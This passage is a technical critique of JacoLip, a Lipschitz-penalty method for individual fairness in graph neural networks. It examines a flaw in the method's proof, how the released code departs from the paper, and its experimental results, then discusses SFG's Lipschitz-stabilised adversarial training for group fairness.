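Jia and colleagues developed JacoLip to improve the ranking kind of individual fairness with a Lipschitz penalty. Their theorem concerns a graph neural network with L message-passing layers and ReLU activations. It states that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most

max over nodes j of ∏ F_l · ‖[J(h_l)]_j‖∞, for l = 1 to L,

where F_l is the number of outputs per node in layer l. The vector [J(h_l)]_j contains the Euclidean norms of the rows of that layer's Jacobian for node j, one row per output. The proof bounds the length of a vector of F_l changes by F_l times the largest change, and then multiplies over the layers. A factor of √F_l would be enough. For the network they use on ACM, a citation dataset, the layers have 16 and 9 outputs, so these factors alone contribute 144 to the bound when 12 would do.

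A more serious problem is that the proof divides the change in a node's output by the change in that node's own features, although in message passing the output also depends on the node's neighbours. Suppose two joined nodes have one feature each, and a layer replaces both features with their average. The derivative of each output with respect to its own node's feature is 1/2, so the formula gives 1/2 for one layer. But raising both features by 1 raises both outputs by 1, so the true constant is at least 1. With two such layers and positive features, the formula gives 1/4, while the true constant is still 1.

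*Promoting Fairness in GNNs* (Jia and Zhang, 2023), the preprint of this work, describes the formula as a limit on the global Lipschitz constant. The conference version calls it a "cumulative" bound, and according to its appendix, the method deliberately leaves out how one node's features affect another node's output. Jia and colleagues argue that including these effects would take too much computation and that a local measure fits individual fairness better.

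The training penalty is simpler than the theorem. For each node i, let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its own features. JacoLip minimises

ordinary loss + μ · max over nodes i of ‖J_i‖_F,

where the last term is the Frobenius norm and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a Jacobian penalty of the kind described in the section on training, so it measures slopes only at the current features and proves nothing about other inputs. A network could also satisfy it while reacting strongly to changes at neighbouring nodes.

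The published code differs from the formula. For each output, it sums the values at all nodes and differentiates the sum with respect to each node's features. This includes effects on neighbours, but effects of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if each of two joined nodes outputs its own feature minus the other's, the two outputs always sum to zero, so the code's penalty is zero even though the network's Lipschitz constant is 2.

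The penalty adds little time or memory to training. On a Facebook network with 4,039 users, it increased the time per training step from 0.284 to 0.297 seconds and memory use from 415 to 420 MiB. Training with the local bounds of Shi and colleagues, which use linear relaxation, took 3.24 seconds per step. Jia and colleagues attribute the small overhead to using only first derivatives, but a gradient penalty can influence the weights only if training differentiates the gradient again.

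### What JacoLip achieved

Jia and colleagues measure fairness with NDCG@10, a score from search engine research. For each node, they rank the ten nodes with the most similar outputs, starting with the most similar, and measure how similar each one is in the input. They divide the input similarity of the node in position k by log₂(k + 1), so early positions count most, and add up the results. Dividing this total by the best possible total gives a score of at most 100%.

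As a simplified example, suppose three nodes have input similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Listing them in that order gives a total of 0.9/1 + 0.5/1.58 + 0.1/2 = 1.27. If the model swaps the first two, the total falls to 1.12 and the score is 1.12/1.27, or 88%.

The table gives accuracy and then NDCG@10, both in per cent and averaged over five runs. Input similarity is based on node features. CS and Physics are networks that link researchers who have written papers together. SGC is a simplified GCN without activation functions between its layers.

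| Data and network | Plain | JacoLip | REDRESS | REDRESS with JacoLip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, GCN | 72.49 / 47.33 | 72.37 / 49.80 | 71.75 / 49.13 | 71.92 / 53.62 |
| ACM, SGC | 68.40 / 55.75 | 73.84 / 62.00 | 67.16 / 58.64 | 72.36 / 69.22 |
| CS, GCN | 90.59 / 50.84 | 90.68 / 55.35 | 90.70 / 55.01 | 90.63 / 68.20 |
| CS, SGC | 87.48 / 74.00 | 90.23 / 74.63 | 90.01 / 76.60 | 90.12 / 77.01 |
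| Physics, GCN | 94.81 / 34.83 | 94.60 / 37.33 | 94.63 / 43.64 | 94.50 / 49.37 |
| Physics, SGC | 94.45 / 49.63 | 94.20 / 50.70 | 94.30 / 53.40 | 93.28 / 59.20 |

On ACM with a GCN, JacoLip raised NDCG@10 by 2.5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. The standard deviations of the two NDCG scores were 1.0 and 0.3, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gain. Across the table, JacoLip on its own added 0.6 to 6.3 points. Some of the paper's percentage changes are wrong. For example, it gives the rise in accuracy from 90.59 to 90.68 as 0.90% instead of 0.10%.

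JacoLip also raised the score of plain neural networks in tests of predicting missing links in three social networks. When similarity was based on features, the largest gain was on Facebook, from 23.07 to 29.47. Adding JacoLip to REDRESS usually helped further, but in one Facebook test that based similarity on the graph's structure, the score fell from 33.53 to 31.62.

The individuals in these tests are research papers, authors and social media users, and the similarity measures come from their word lists, profiles and connections. Nobody chose these measures as a standard for fair treatment. Jia and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no labels for sensitive attributes, but without those labels the tests cannot show whether the network treats demographic groups differently.

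### Why a small constant doesn't preserve rankings

Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten also divides its Lipschitz constant and the JacoLip penalty by ten. The distances between outputs shrink by the same factor, so each node's ranking of the others stays the same. A smaller constant therefore doesn't by itself make a ranking fair.

Three nodes with features 0, 1 and 3 show that the two properties can even point in opposite directions:

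| Outputs | Lipschitz constant on these nodes | Node nearest to the first, by output | Ranking preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | the third | no |
| 0, 10, 30 | 10 | the second | yes |

Jia and colleagues connect the two ideas in an appendix, where they state, without deriving it, that the ranking loss is proportional to a Lipschitz term.

A guarantee about rankings also needs a lower bound. Suppose the distance between two outputs is always at least m times and at most L times the distance between the inputs. If node k is more than L/m times as far from node i as node j is, then k's output is also further from i's than j's output is. Scaling all the outputs changes neither the rankings nor the ratio L/m. FSW-GNN, the network from the previous section, has both kinds of bound, so it comes closer to meeting this condition than a network with a Lipschitz penalty.

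Jia and colleagues' own tests also show that making the constant smaller doesn't reliably improve rankings. They varied the strength of the penalty for a GCN on the CS data:

| μ | Accuracy | NDCG@10, feature similarity | NDCG@10, structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.59 | 50.84 | 18.29 |
| 0.000001 | 90.18 | 66.26 | 19.42 |
| 0.00001 | 90.23 | 67.91 | 26.82 |
| 0.0001 | 90.20 | 68.32 | 31.82 |
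| 0.001 | 90.96 | 63.56 | 19.62 |
| 0.01 | 89.96 | 48.98 | 10.66 |
| 0.1 | 60.18 | 37.67 | 4.11 |

The accuracy column comes from the tests with feature similarity. The paper labels these values AUC, but the first value matches the plain network's accuracy in the main results. The strongest penalty gives the worst rankings by both measures. InFoRM's penalty, which also pulls the outputs of similar nodes together, lowered NDCG@10 on ACM from 47.33 to 39.79.

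As the penalty weight μ approaches zero, the scores should return to those of a network trained without the penalty. The structural score nearly does, but the feature score is still 66.26 when μ is one millionth. The rows with a penalty probably include REDRESS, because the best values in the table match those for REDRESS with JacoLip. That would explain only part of the increase, since REDRESS alone scores 55.01. Either an extremely weak penalty produces the rest, or something else differs between the runs.

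The experimental results are still useful. On these datasets, networks trained with a moderate Jacobian penalty usually ranked similar nodes more faithfully, with little loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that the ordinary loss is low only when some scores are large, so the network can't simply shrink every output and has to reduce its steepest responses instead. Users should choose μ by measuring the rankings on separate data, because neither the theorem nor a low penalty guarantees fair treatment of any particular pair.

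### Stabilising adversarial training for group fairness

SFG, a group fairness method from Chen and colleagues, uses a Lipschitz bound for a different purpose, to keep its training stable.

Many methods for group fairness on graphs train two networks against each other. One produces representations of the nodes, and the other predicts each node's sensitive attribute from them. *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) describes FairVGNN as masking the feature channels that correlate with the sensitive attribute and clamping the network's weights. A mask multiplies each feature by a number, usually between 0 and 1, to keep or suppress it.

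The masks change during training, so the classifier receives different inputs even for the same node. If a feature has the value 2 and its mask changes from 0.9 to 0.4, the classifier's input changes by 1. The output could then change by up to 10 if the classifier has a Lipschitz bound of 10, but by at most 1 if the bound is 1. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier bounds were too loose, so they train under the tight bound described in the previous section.

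SFG also changes the loss. For each masked version of the data, it takes the square root of the average of

max(0, node's loss − η)²,

where η is a threshold. Nodes with a loss below η drop out. With η = 0.4, nodes with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 contribute 0, 0.01 and 2.56. Chen and colleagues say that this stops the network from overfitting some nodes in pursuit of fairness. The squaring also gives great influence to nodes with very high losses, which may include nodes with wrong labels.

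Chen and colleagues report that, on three real-world datasets, SFG trained stably and was fairer and more accurate than other adversarial methods. This supports using the bound to stabilise training, but the bound doesn't make the outcomes fair. If the input includes a sensitive attribute coded as 0 or 1, a 1-Lipschitz score can still differ by 1 between two people who differ only in that attribute, so the adversarial training has to remove that difference.

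A small gap between groups can also hide poor decisions. A lender that approves everyone has equal approval rates across groups, but it approves every applicant who will default. *FairGSE* (2025) addresses this problem in graph networks and aims for fairness without high false positive rates.

A Lipschitz bound could contribute directly to group fairness if the groups' representations were also close together. *FairGSE* mentions DAB-GNN, which uses the Wasserstein distance to limit differences between representations. If the Wasserstein distance between two groups' representations is 0.05 and the approval probability has a Lipschitz bound of 2 with respect to the representation, the groups' approval rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to estimate the distance isn't suitable for this guarantee because it may underestimate it. Pairing the members of two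 equally large groups one-to-one is safer, since the average distance between paired members is at least the Wasserstein distance between the two groups of those members.
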